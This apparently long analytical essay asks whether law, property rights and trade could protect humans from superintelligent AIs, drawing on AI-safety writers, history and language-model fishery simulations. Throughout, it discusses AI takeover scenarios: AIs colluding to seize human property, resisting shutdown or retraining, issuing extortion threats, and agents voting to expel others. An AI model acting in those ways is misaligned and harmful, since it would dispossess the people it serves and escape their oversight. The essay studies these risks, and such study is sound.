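Humans might not need to take part in the AIs' negotiations if AIs kept the peace among themselves through laws that also covered humans. Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where people valued their skills, goods were cheap and the law limited theft and violence. They would care much less about how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values.

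Hanson compared humans among vastly more capable AIs to people choosing a country to retire in, who don't need the locals to value their skills. He concluded that it matters more for humans and AIs to share an acceptable law than to share values. He later made the same comparison for humans among uploads.

One reader replied that anyone who could build law-abiding robots could presumably give them other good values too, but Hanson's argument didn't depend on AIs valuing the law. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted the next day, he asked why people don't kill retirees and divide up their savings. Organising this would take a lot of work, so the victims would have to be rich enough to make it worthwhile. A second robbery would be easier to organise, and everyone who had joined in the first would have more reason to fear becoming victims themselves. Retirees are also protected by their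 personal ties, through which they would hear of the plan early, retaliate and suggest someone else to rob. Hanson expected the same reasons to restrain AIs, as long as they gained power gradually and stayed well integrated with humans.

The comparison has an obvious gap. Young workers expect to be retirees one day, but no AI expects to become a human.

### Why an AI might fear being next

To fill this gap, Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs earn wages, make contracts and own things. An AI with savings would have something to lose if property stopped being secure. Assadi compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose total wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people everywhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing.

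Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories, land and crops, and industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the seizures caused. And the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who ran the farms and factories, whereas robbing people who produce nothing might do much less damage.

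In AXRP's February 2026 interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan raised the concern that AIs could agree to protect everyone who does useful work and exclude everyone who doesn't. Assadi answered that AIs become obsolete too. He gave the example of three kinds of AI, A, B and C, ordered from weakest to strongest. A can still earn a living, but it can foresee a time when nobody will want its work and it will depend on its savings. If A helps rob humans for being useless, it sets a precedent for B and C to rob it later.

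The more humans own, the stronger this fear must be to protect them. Suppose humans own 10 per cent of everything and many AIs share the rest equally. Seizing the human share would raise each AI's wealth from 0.9 units to 1. If the precedent then gave each AI a probability *p* of losing everything, its expected wealth would be 1 − *p*, so it would gain on average whenever *p* was below 10 per cent. If the seizure also shrank the economy by 5 per cent, it would gain only when *p* was below about 5 per cent.

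If humans owned half of everything, AIs could expect to gain by robbing them even if the robbery gave each AI a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, assuming it did no economic damage. By this reasoning, humans are safest when they own little, but they will start out owning nearly everything. The temptation to rob them would therefore be greatest early on, though the AIs would also be weaker then and need humans more.

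### When AIs could do without property

Assadi accepts that AIs will keep the existing rules only if they would lose more than they would gain by switching to others. The article considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligence, for AIs with superhuman powers of coordination, or for all AIs but no humans.

Assadi concedes that the argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, because that AI wouldn't need the existing economy and nobody else's reaction would matter to it. Such a leap could happen if AIs improved their own software faster and faster. In a model that Assadi discusses, this happens if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Assadi thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that recent AI research had been this productive. But AIs improving themselves this quickly would be limited to the chips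 they already had and would have to generate their own data, so Assadi put the chance of such accelerating improvement at only 5 to 10 per cent.

In the AXRP interview, Assadi also put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi attributed much of the remaining risk to a sudden leap by one AI.

AIs that could act as one, for example by merging as Dai proposed, would have no use for property among themselves or for laws to protect them from each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, make a similar point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* on the book's website. They suggest that AIs might fuse their minds or build a joint successor to avoid wasteful competition.

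Assadi told AXRP that merging seemed pointless and that people talk about it because it sounds cool. This is a poor answer to Dai, who argued that merging saves the resources AIs would spend enforcing contracts. Assadi's article gives a better answer, which is that a jointly built machine might have hidden flaws. If AIs couldn't rule these out, they might merge only into a few large blocs that didn't trust each other enough to go further. These blocs would still need some law between them. But five blocs could agree to rob humans much more easily than 5,000 separate AIs could, and each bloc could better judge whether it was likely to be robbed next.

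### Hens, pigs and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that robbing humans would set a precedent for AIs to rob each other. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs could likewise consistently respect each other's property while ignoring humans' claims. AIs might not have to guess at each other's honesty from how they treated humans, because they could inspect each other's minds.

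The site also imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. We could reasonably predict that the mice wouldn't stay in charge, even though nobody could predict the date of the revolution.

Assadi thinks comparisons with animals are misleading. People don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand offers, even if they can't follow everything superintelligences do. Similarly, Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though he may understand little about how Amazon organises its business.

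Amazon and the ice cream seller live under one law despite being very unequal. But both answer to courts and police that neither controls, and the seller can vote. In a world of superintelligences, the strongest AIs might also be the police. The example shows that the strong can leave the weak alone when someone stronger makes them, but not that the strongest would do so unprompted.

Filan raised the example of pigs, which people kill even though pigs in some sense understand not wanting to die, if not contracts. Filan argued that if people really reasoned that they might be next, those who expected superintelligence would stop eating pigs to avoid setting a bad example for AIs. Assadi replied that animals kill too, so people who eat them aren't breaking a rule that both sides keep. Assadi added that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas AIs will know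 from the start that more capable AIs are coming.

Assadi wondered aloud about becoming a vegetarian again. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on the risks of AI still eat meat, although fewer do than in the general population. They have heard the argument and easily ignored it. This is not quite a fair test, because an AI would certainly notice the precedent set by a mass seizure of human property, but not one set by a single person's diet.

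Filan also worried that AIs might discover a way of coordinating as far beyond contracts as contracts are beyond anything ants can do, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already found every important method. Assadi answered that some AIs would be left out too, and would have reason to side with humans. For example, the most advanced AIs might do 60 per cent of the economy's work and weaker AIs the other 40 per cent. If the advanced AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike, demand higher wages or threaten to blow up their own data centres before anyone could seize them.

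The AIs' laws would protect humans only while the advanced AIs needed the weaker ones. Filan pointed out that an AI that captures another's computers can run copies of itself on them, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people. Assadi thought smaller models might always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so a conqueror would have to build more of them. But the conqueror could build ones that were content to work without owning anything.

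### A line between AIs and humans

The advanced AIs might be able to reassure the weaker ones with a rule that protects all AIs and only AIs. An AI might worry about a rule against "useless" agents because it could become useless itself, but it would have less to fear from a rule against humans, which has a clear boundary. AIs with conflicting goals might also share an interest in such a rule, because humans own things that all of them could use and may be able to shut any of them down. The two misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* support each other against humans for reasons like these. They can do so without liking each other's goals, as long as they agree on how to divide the gains.

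Assadi replies that there are countless ways to divide the world's population, and most never lead to war. AIs might instead form alliances that each include some humans. Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would make an alliance against humans more likely, because it would give all AIs the same grievance. This is a good argument against treating AIs as slaves. But AIs with full rights could still gain by taking human property, and they could still easily tell who was human.

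Robbing humans would be harder for AIs if the two populations were thoroughly mixed. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and used the same courts, seizing human property would disrupt the AIs' own affairs. AIs that wanted to rob humans would also have to decide whether uploads counted as human, and uploads who weren't sure of the answer would have reason to oppose the robbery. Hanson recommended this kind of integration for uploads in a 1994 essay, which he quotes in Overcoming Bias. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

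Even if robbing humans was a bad idea for every AI, one of them might do it anyway. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, and that once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Assadi told AXRP that such a chain reaction was "somewhat concerning", but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system. Whether they would do so for humans depends on whether they saw the first robbery as a threat to themselves, a point Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

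### Giving AIs something to lose by fighting

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes similar rights for a different reason. Its model treats all AIs as a single player, so no AI has to fear the others. The AIs leave humans in peace only if they gain more from dealing with humans than from attacking them.

The law currently treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to stop this. In one model of this conflict, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

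| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

A law against deleting AIs might not help. Suppose there were 5,000 units to divide, and humans could still make AIs work for them but had to treat them better, so that AIs who obeyed got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. AIs would rather obey than get 1,000 by fighting, and humans would rather use AIs than get 3,000 by ignoring them. But this works only because the total is large enough. If it were 3,999, humans couldn't give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AIs might also expect humans to repeal the law later, since every improvement in the AIs' treatment leaves humans with less.

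Trade benefits both humans and AIs. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If courts will enforce the contract, each side gains 3 from a typical trade in the model. A successful attack gains the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade, which could otherwise go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000. A contract not to attack would be useless by itself, because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it.

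This calculation gives the last of the 1,667 trades the same weight as the first. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that dealings would end for some other reason, AIs could expect only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 from trading, and attacking peaceful humans would be better for them. Trading would be better only if the chance were below 0.06 per cent, or below 6 per cent if each trade were worth 300. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, and that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed. With enough discounting, though, no number of trades would be enough. AIs that won a war could also keep producing things with what they captured, so the value of attacking might grow over time too.

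Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other. Suppose peace is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run and the other payoffs stay the same. An AI does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that humans will attack is above one in two. If peace is worth 10,000, it does better by attacking only if it thinks that chance is above five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work without pay, because doing so then would be convincing evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

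### When humans have nothing left to sell

Humans could sell land, energy and computers to AIs only until the AIs had bought everything they wanted. After that, peace in this model would depend on whether human labour was worth anything to the AIs.

Trading with humans might benefit AIs even if AIs were better than humans at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. If it used some of its computing power to steer robots that repair its servers, it would find fewer primes. It would do better to hire humans for the repairs if it could pay them with something that took little computing power to produce. Economists would say that humans have a comparative advantage in repairs, and this advantage can last however capable the AI becomes.

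Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that humans can live on. If the AI were short of energy instead of chips, humans would be using up energy it needed. A human body uses about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If a robot could do the same day's work with 1 kilowatt-hour, the AI would waste energy by feeding the human. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

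They also accept that giving AIs rights would not protect humans from a "high-power" AI, one that could defeat them with almost no losses and did not need their work. Their proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. Rights could even increase the danger if an AI of moderate power used its earnings to become a high-power one. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Another suggestion is a "dead hand" system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. Like the automatic retaliation in Critch's "Flash War", it could never be allowed to go off by accident.

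*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt about trade. In the paper's model, each agent spends a fixed share of its money on each of the others and uses the rest to produce things for itself. The total amount of money never changes. Each agent cares about its long-run average benefit, which is the money it holds multiplied by the benefit it gets from each dollar.

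Cai and colleagues prove that, with two agents, neither will buy from the other in equilibrium unless doing so at least doubles what it gets from a dollar. Suppose an AI spends all its money on a human's products. The human gets 1 unit of benefit per dollar from producing things at home and *b* units per dollar from the AI's products. If the human buys nothing from the AI, the human ends up with all the money and gets 1. If the human buys everything from the AI, each holds half the money on average, and the human gets *b*/2. Buying from the AI is therefore better only if *b* is above 2.

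If the AI buys nothing from the human, the human never gets back any money spent on the AI's products and eventually runs out. The human therefore does better to buy nothing, however good the products are. For larger groups, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which the weaker agents buy nothing from much more powerful ones. The powerful agents then do nothing for the weaker ones, but can still trade with each other.

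The proof depends heavily on looking only at the long run. Someone with cancer would sensibly spend their last dollar on a cure, even if the money never came back. The model also leaves out economic growth and any income from shares or rent, which Hanson and Assadi say humans would live on. If humans owned part of an AI company, some of what they spent there would come back as dividends. The result is more worrying for Salib and Goldstein's argument, because if AIs and humans have stopped trading, AIs would lose no trade by attacking.

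### A few AIs on humans' side

The arguments so far assume that the AIs don't care about humans. Assadi argues that property rights would give companies a reason to build AIs that do. If an AI owned its wages, its developer could recover the cost of training it only if the AI chose to pay. Filan suspects that companies would then stop building AIs. Assadi replies that they would stop only if alignment turned out to be hard, in which case a pause might be welcome. He adds that the law could guarantee developers a share of the wages. However, an AI that wants to pay its developer might not care about anyone else.

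Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align and later ones to drift away from human values. Property rights would then gradually replace alignment as humans' main protection. Some AIs might still care about humans at that point, and the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that even a few aligned AIs could bargain on humans' behalf.

A few AIs that care about humans might be enough to protect them, because humans need so little. Suppose these AIs hold 5 per cent of all resources. The other AIs could gain 0.01 per cent by using the Earth for raw materials, while the caring AIs would give up as much as 2 per cent to save it. Both sides would be better off if the caring AIs gave the others any amount between these two figures in exchange for leaving the Earth alone. In this example, the caring AIs can protect humans without winning a war or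 persuading the others to share their values.

Even a law that protected only AIs might help humans. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the man can take his hen's eggs but his neighbour can't, because the man owns the hen. Similarly, if a friendly AI owned the land where humans lived, other AIs might have to leave it alone. Humans would be safe only as long as that AI kept the land and continued to care about them, because they would have no legal claim of their own.

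William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider trade between value systems more generally in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). If groups want different things, each can give up what matters least to it to get what matters most, so the future could go well even if many powerful agents don't care about doing good. But they warn that this kind of bargaining is vulnerable to threats.

In the example, an AI with no use for the Earth could threaten to destroy it unless the friendly AIs gave it nearly 2 per cent of all resources. The more they cared about humans, the more they would be willing to give up. If they gave in, other AIs might make the same threat, but if they refused, an AI might carry it out. They could commit in advance never to give in, but the threatening AI could commit first, as in the commitment races that Kokotajlo described.

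A law against extortion would help protect humans, and AIs might want one for their own sake. Any AI that cares about something fragile can be extorted by threats to destroy it, whether that is humans, works of art or a factory that took a century to build. Such AIs could agree to punish anyone who threatened what another AI valued, and humans would benefit without being parties to the agreement. AIs that wanted only raw materials would have less reason to join, since rivals would gain less leverage by threatening things that can be replaced.

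## What human history suggests

Fishing villages, treaty conferences and colonial wars show how people behaved when they had to live with the results, which models and scenarios can't show. But the parties were all humans with one body each, similar intelligence and some ability to pity one another, and their relative power usually took years to change. The record is also selective, since few people would be left to write about nuclear restraint if it had failed badly enough. And with centuries of cases to choose from, a writer could find examples to support the claim that the strong always rob the weak, or that they rarely do. The cases below are better evidence of what agreements depended on than of how often AIs would reach them.

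### Taking turns at sea

In the early 1970s about 100 fishers worked off Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, and sometimes fought over the best spots. Ostrom (1990), a political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water, describes how they worked out a solution themselves through more than a decade of trial and error. Every September they listed the licensed fishers and the usable sites, which were far enough apart that nets at one didn't block the fish from the next. The fishers drew lots for a starting site. Each day until January they all moved one site east, and after that one site west, so everyone had an equal chance at the best places. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, there were 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983, so some fishers drew no starting site and waited their turn.

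The fishers can enforce the system without police. Whoever has a good site that day will be there early, so anyone who tries to take it will meet the person with the most reason to object. The other fishers take that person's side because they want their own turns respected. They have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, explains why the daily rotation matters. Suppose a good site yields 14 a day and a poor one 6, and two boats at the same site split the catch. If two fishers drew lots once for the whole season, the loser would get 6 a day at the poor site but 7 by moving to the good one, so the agreement would break down. If they swap every day, each averages 10. A fisher could still gain 1 on a poor-site day by joining the other at the good site, but if the other then abandoned the rotation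 too, both would get only 7 a day. In a larger fleet, a boat that refused to leave a good site would wrong a different neighbour every day.

Ostrom compared Alanya with other shared resources, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had collapsed. Eight broad conditions, rather than any specific rule, explained the difference. The lasting systems had clear limits on who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions. Most users could help change the rules, and the users or people answerable to them did the monitoring. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, users could get disputes heard quickly and cheaply, and governments respected the users' right to organise. Where the resource was part of a larger system, small groups worked within bigger ones. Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* cites a review of over 100 later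 studies, two thirds of which supported this pattern.

By these standards, Alanya is fragile. Any licensed fisher can join, so a rush of newcomers could ruin it. This would be a much bigger problem among AIs, because one newcomer could become thousands by copying itself.

### Phasing out CFCs

Ostrom's largest case had about 15,000 users, all in one country. Protecting the ozone layer was a much harder test of cooperation. In 1974 two chemists found that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production, and by 2009 every country had joined the agreement.

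*Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) found that the Montreal Protocol met many of Ostrom's conditions, including broad participation, monitoring and a fair division of costs. It had no scale of increasing penalties. A few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition once it had developed substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont was pursuing its own interests, since CFCs were becoming less profitable and a ban offered it a better market. Rich countries paid poorer ones to comply, and the International Science Council notes that limits on trade with non-members discouraged countries from staying out. By making it worthwhile to join, negotiators avoided having to persuade everyone to act against their interests.

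Even so, someone cheated. Countries had reported ending CFC production by 2010, but emissions of one gas, CFC-11, then rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year to about 70,000, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021). Scientists noticed because the gas spreads around the world and was disappearing more slowly than expected. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. After they announced the problem in 2018, emissions fell to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Gaps in the monitoring network kept them from locating the other sources.

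The ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole among the weakest since the early 1990s. But the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use to make other products, and Reimann et al. (2026) found that about 3.6 per cent of these leak, compared with 0.5 per cent in earlier projections. MIT reports that this could delay recovery from 2066 to 2073. The monitoring network that detected the CFC-11 violation is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

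Countries with little influence over the Montreal Protocol benefited from it because the powerful countries depended on the same ozone layer. AIs might make an equally good agreement to protect something they all needed, such as a stable power supply. They would have less reason to protect the ozone layer, because ultraviolet radiation would not put them at risk of skin cancer.

### Nuclear restraint

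No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fearon's theory of war would suggest that the destruction both superpowers expected left them plenty of room for a bargain. They also had decades to learn to deal with each other. They set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, and agreed in 1972 not to interfere with the satellites that counted each other's missiles. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them as of 2026. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

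Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

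Decades without nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. But at the same yearly risk, a war within a century would be more likely than not. The record so far is too short to show whether the risk is that high or much lower.

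Restraint between the superpowers during the Cold War did not protect everyone else. Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro. Wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions of people while the superpowers avoided open war with each other.

### How farming spread

When farming began, nobody could have organised a worldwide agreement about it. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Assadi writes that over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change.

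Even slightly faster growth would have been enough for farmers to far outnumber foragers. If a farming population grew just 0.1 per cent a year faster than its foraging neighbours, its size relative to theirs would increase almost 150-fold over 5,000 years. Ancient DNA supports this account in Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from people who had come from Anatolia. Elsewhere, foragers may have started planting crops because it suited them at the time. Competition was probably the main reason farming spread, but these people left no writing, so it's hard to be sure what they wanted.

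The spread of farming shows what can happen when groups cannot coordinate, but superintelligences may be able to. Countries today can often resist competitive pressure. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and even though cheaper energy might help them compete. Assadi warns that this freedom may not last. People now live far above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for competition to settle on the most effective institutions. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition could again leave people little choice.

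### The partition of Africa

The partition of Africa closely resembles the shut-out deal. In the winter of 1884–85, fourteen governments, nearly all of them European and none African, met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new claims in Africa.

Historians such as Simon Katzenellenbogen have pointed out that most of Africa's borders came from separate deals, many made after the conference, and not from the conference itself, as is often believed. These deals treated Africans as something to trade. In 1890, for instance, Germany accepted British control of Zanzibar as part of a bargain that gave Germany Heligoland, a small North Sea island. The same year, a conference in Brussels restricted sales of modern rifles across much of Africa as part of a campaign against the slave trade. The restrictions also made it harder for Africans to resist conquest.

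The European powers managed to divide Africa without fighting one another, though Britain and France came close to war over Sudan in 1898. This was a success in the sense that powerful rivals avoided a destructive race, but by 1914 Europeans ruled about nine tenths of the continent.

The Berlin agreement even included a promise to protect Africans' welfare. The promise covered the Congo, where King Leopold II of Belgium then set up a private state. His agents took hostages and killed people to force others to collect rubber. The population may have fallen by millions, although there was no earlier census to compare with. The Congolese had no way to enforce the promise. Missionaries, a British consul and campaigners in Europe and America eventually publicised the abuses, and Belgium took the territory from Leopold in 1908.

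### Tasmania

In the AXRP interview, Assadi called the British conquest of Tasmania the closest historical case to the kind of AI takeover people worry about. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had been isolated for about 10,000 years and had much simpler technology than the colonists who arrived in 1803. They were legally British subjects, but the courts wouldn't accept evidence from people who couldn't swear a Christian oath, and colonists who killed Aboriginal Tasmanians almost never faced trial.

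Historians of Tasmania, including Lyndall Ryan and Nicholas Clements, consider what followed a war, whereas Assadi described it as decentralised killings. The colony's governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent more than 2,000 men across the country in a line to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. The fighting killed more than 200 colonists and, by common estimates, 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Officials moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Only 47 people were still alive to leave in 1847.

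Assadi also called the Tasmanians "basically extinct", but mentioned a small population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. The claim of extinction is disputed. Aboriginal communities still live in Tasmania, and about 30,000 of the state's residents identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

Assadi thinks humans would fare better among AIs because the gap in ability would start out small and both sides would already share a system of property. Since Assadi accepts that the gap may eventually become just as large, the argument depends mainly on the shared system of property. Arthur later took a similar view of Tasmania, writing that it had been a fatal error not to make a treaty at the start.

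### Who kept their land

The Cherokee of the south-eastern United States had treaties with the federal government. By the 1820s many of them farmed much as their white neighbours did, and they had a written constitution modelled partly on the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing most of the Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died.

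This is a serious problem for the argument that shared property rights would protect humans. Assadi answers that Jackson acted irrationally, because other tribes learned that they couldn't trust the United States. But the country later took most of their land too, so losing their trust doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan is a better guide to what a rational conqueror would do. Jefferson wanted to help tribes adopt modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to pressure them into selling the rest. Assadi considers this plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. A rational superintelligence might likewise leave humans alive and take most of what they own.

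Some conquered groups kept more of their land or status. Relatives of the Aztec emperor joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala, which had helped Spain defeat the Aztecs, kept some of its lands. The rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs throughout British rule in India. According to Assadi, Mongol conquerors considered turning China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. In all these cases a small number of conquerors needed local people to fight, govern or pay taxes. The benefits didn't always reach ordinary people. Mexico's native population fell by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent in the century after the conquest, largely because of disease.

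In two African cases, weaker societies protected themselves without being useful to a conqueror. Ethiopia bought European rifles, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent. In 1895 three chiefs from what is now Botswana toured Britain to stop the government from handing their lands to Cecil Rhodes's company. British churches supported them, and they kept most of the land from the company. Ethiopia could exploit rivalries among its European suppliers, and the chiefs found allies inside the stronger society. Humans might be able to do the same if AIs remained divided or some of them cared about humans.

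### From human history to AIs

Powerful AIs might be few, as the main CFC producers and the nuclear superpowers were. That would make it easier for them to agree, but the colonial powers were also few, which helped them agree to divide Africa.

AIs would probably deal with each other repeatedly too, and much more often than fishers who redraw their lots once a year. This would encourage them to keep their promises as long as none of them expected to win outright. Jackson had less reason to keep promises to the Cherokee because he had little to fear from future dealings with them.

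Monitoring would matter as much to AIs as it does to humans, but it might be harder for them than for the fishers in Alanya, who can all see when a boat is in the wrong place. A secret training run is more like a secret CFC factory, which outsiders have to detect from its effects. Exposing the CFC-11 violation took about five years. That was soon enough for a gas that does its damage over decades, but it would be far too late if an AI could overtake its rivals in months.

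Rapid change also makes negotiation harder. The fishers had a decade to experiment, and the Montreal agreement came 13 years after the discovery that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Superintelligences would negotiate faster than diplomats, but they would still have to wait to see how a new rule worked in practice, and the balance of power between them might change in the meantime.

Punishment could also work differently among AIs. Alanya's fishers will defend their turns by force if necessary, and the leaders who avoided nuclear war knew that they might die in one. Such threats would have less effect on an AI with copies in several places, though rivals could still target its computing power or its goals.

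Human agreements may also rely on habits that AIs don't share. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people who had a chance to talk often kept their promises even though nobody could enforce them. Groups that chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the highest possible return. Purely selfish players would have ignored the promises and never paid to fine anyone.

Sympathy mattered even more when the people in need of protection were outsiders. Both the campaign against Leopold and the churches' help for the Botswana chiefs depended on people who cared about strangers with no power over them. Such people were too few or too late to save most of the victims of colonial rule, even though conquerors and conquered belonged to the same species. Superintelligences would have no reason to start such a campaign unless their makers had given them some concern for humans.

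## Experiments and field evidence with present AI agents

Researchers can put AI agents in charge of a simulated fishery, change one rule and run the simulation again, whereas nobody can rerun the Montreal negotiations with different delegates. Most of these agents are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They read the rules of a game in plain English and reply with a move.

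### Fisheries run by language models

In GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), several agents share a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 units. Under the rules given in *Theory of Scene* (2026) for the same game, a run lasts at most 12 rounds and ends early if the stock drops below 5 units.

If five agents catch 10 units each per round, the 50 that remain grow back to 100, and each agent has caught 120 units after 12 rounds. If they catch 11 each, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth round, having caught only 39 units each in total.

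GovSim's agents could talk between rounds, but few of the models available in 2024 kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures came from agents that couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. The agents did better when Piatti and colleagues added a line about what would happen if everyone caught the same amount. A superintelligence wouldn't need that line, so these early collapses are weak evidence about how superintelligences would treat a shared resource.

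In a more recent version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents can govern themselves. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round and starves if its catch and savings can't cover this. The agents can propose laws as short computer programs, preview what each law would do, and vote. The software then enforces any law that wins a majority. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3.

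When the lake could feed everyone, 75 per cent of the communities with laws reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without. This difference fits what Ostrom found among human fishers, but it could be luck. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time in a single comparison, and about 21 per cent of the time after Rehm adjusted for making six comparisons.

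Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. With laws, 2.5 per cent of communities avoided starvation, and without them none did. The agents often proposed expulsion as the remedy. Laws whose preview named a member to expel made up 17 per cent of all proposals across the three versions of the lake, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed.

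Rehm then reran the vote on one law with small changes. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round. A gap remained when agents were shown the full program, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

Concern for others doesn't fully explain the reluctance. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion laws 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3 per cent of the time when it named the model itself. The models' principles were also easy to change. Agents accepted their own removal between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on a single sentence added to the prompt.

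The software enforced every law, so these communities failed at bargaining over who should bear a loss. Two changes each raised the share that avoided starvation to 27.5 per cent, or 11 of 40 runs. When the agents were allowed to reason for longer, all 11 successful communities expelled somebody. When the community was given a reserve of 100 units, 10 of the 11 kept all five members.

If AIs behaved similarly, humans would be safer among AIs with abundant resources than among AIs that only thought harder. The votes on delayed removals are more worrying. AIs that would reject an open attack on humans might still pass a law that, after a certain date, cut off supplies to anyone who produced nothing, which would exclude humans without naming them. But Rehm's agents were voting on imaginary fish, and most were small or medium-sized models whose votes could be reversed by a single sentence.

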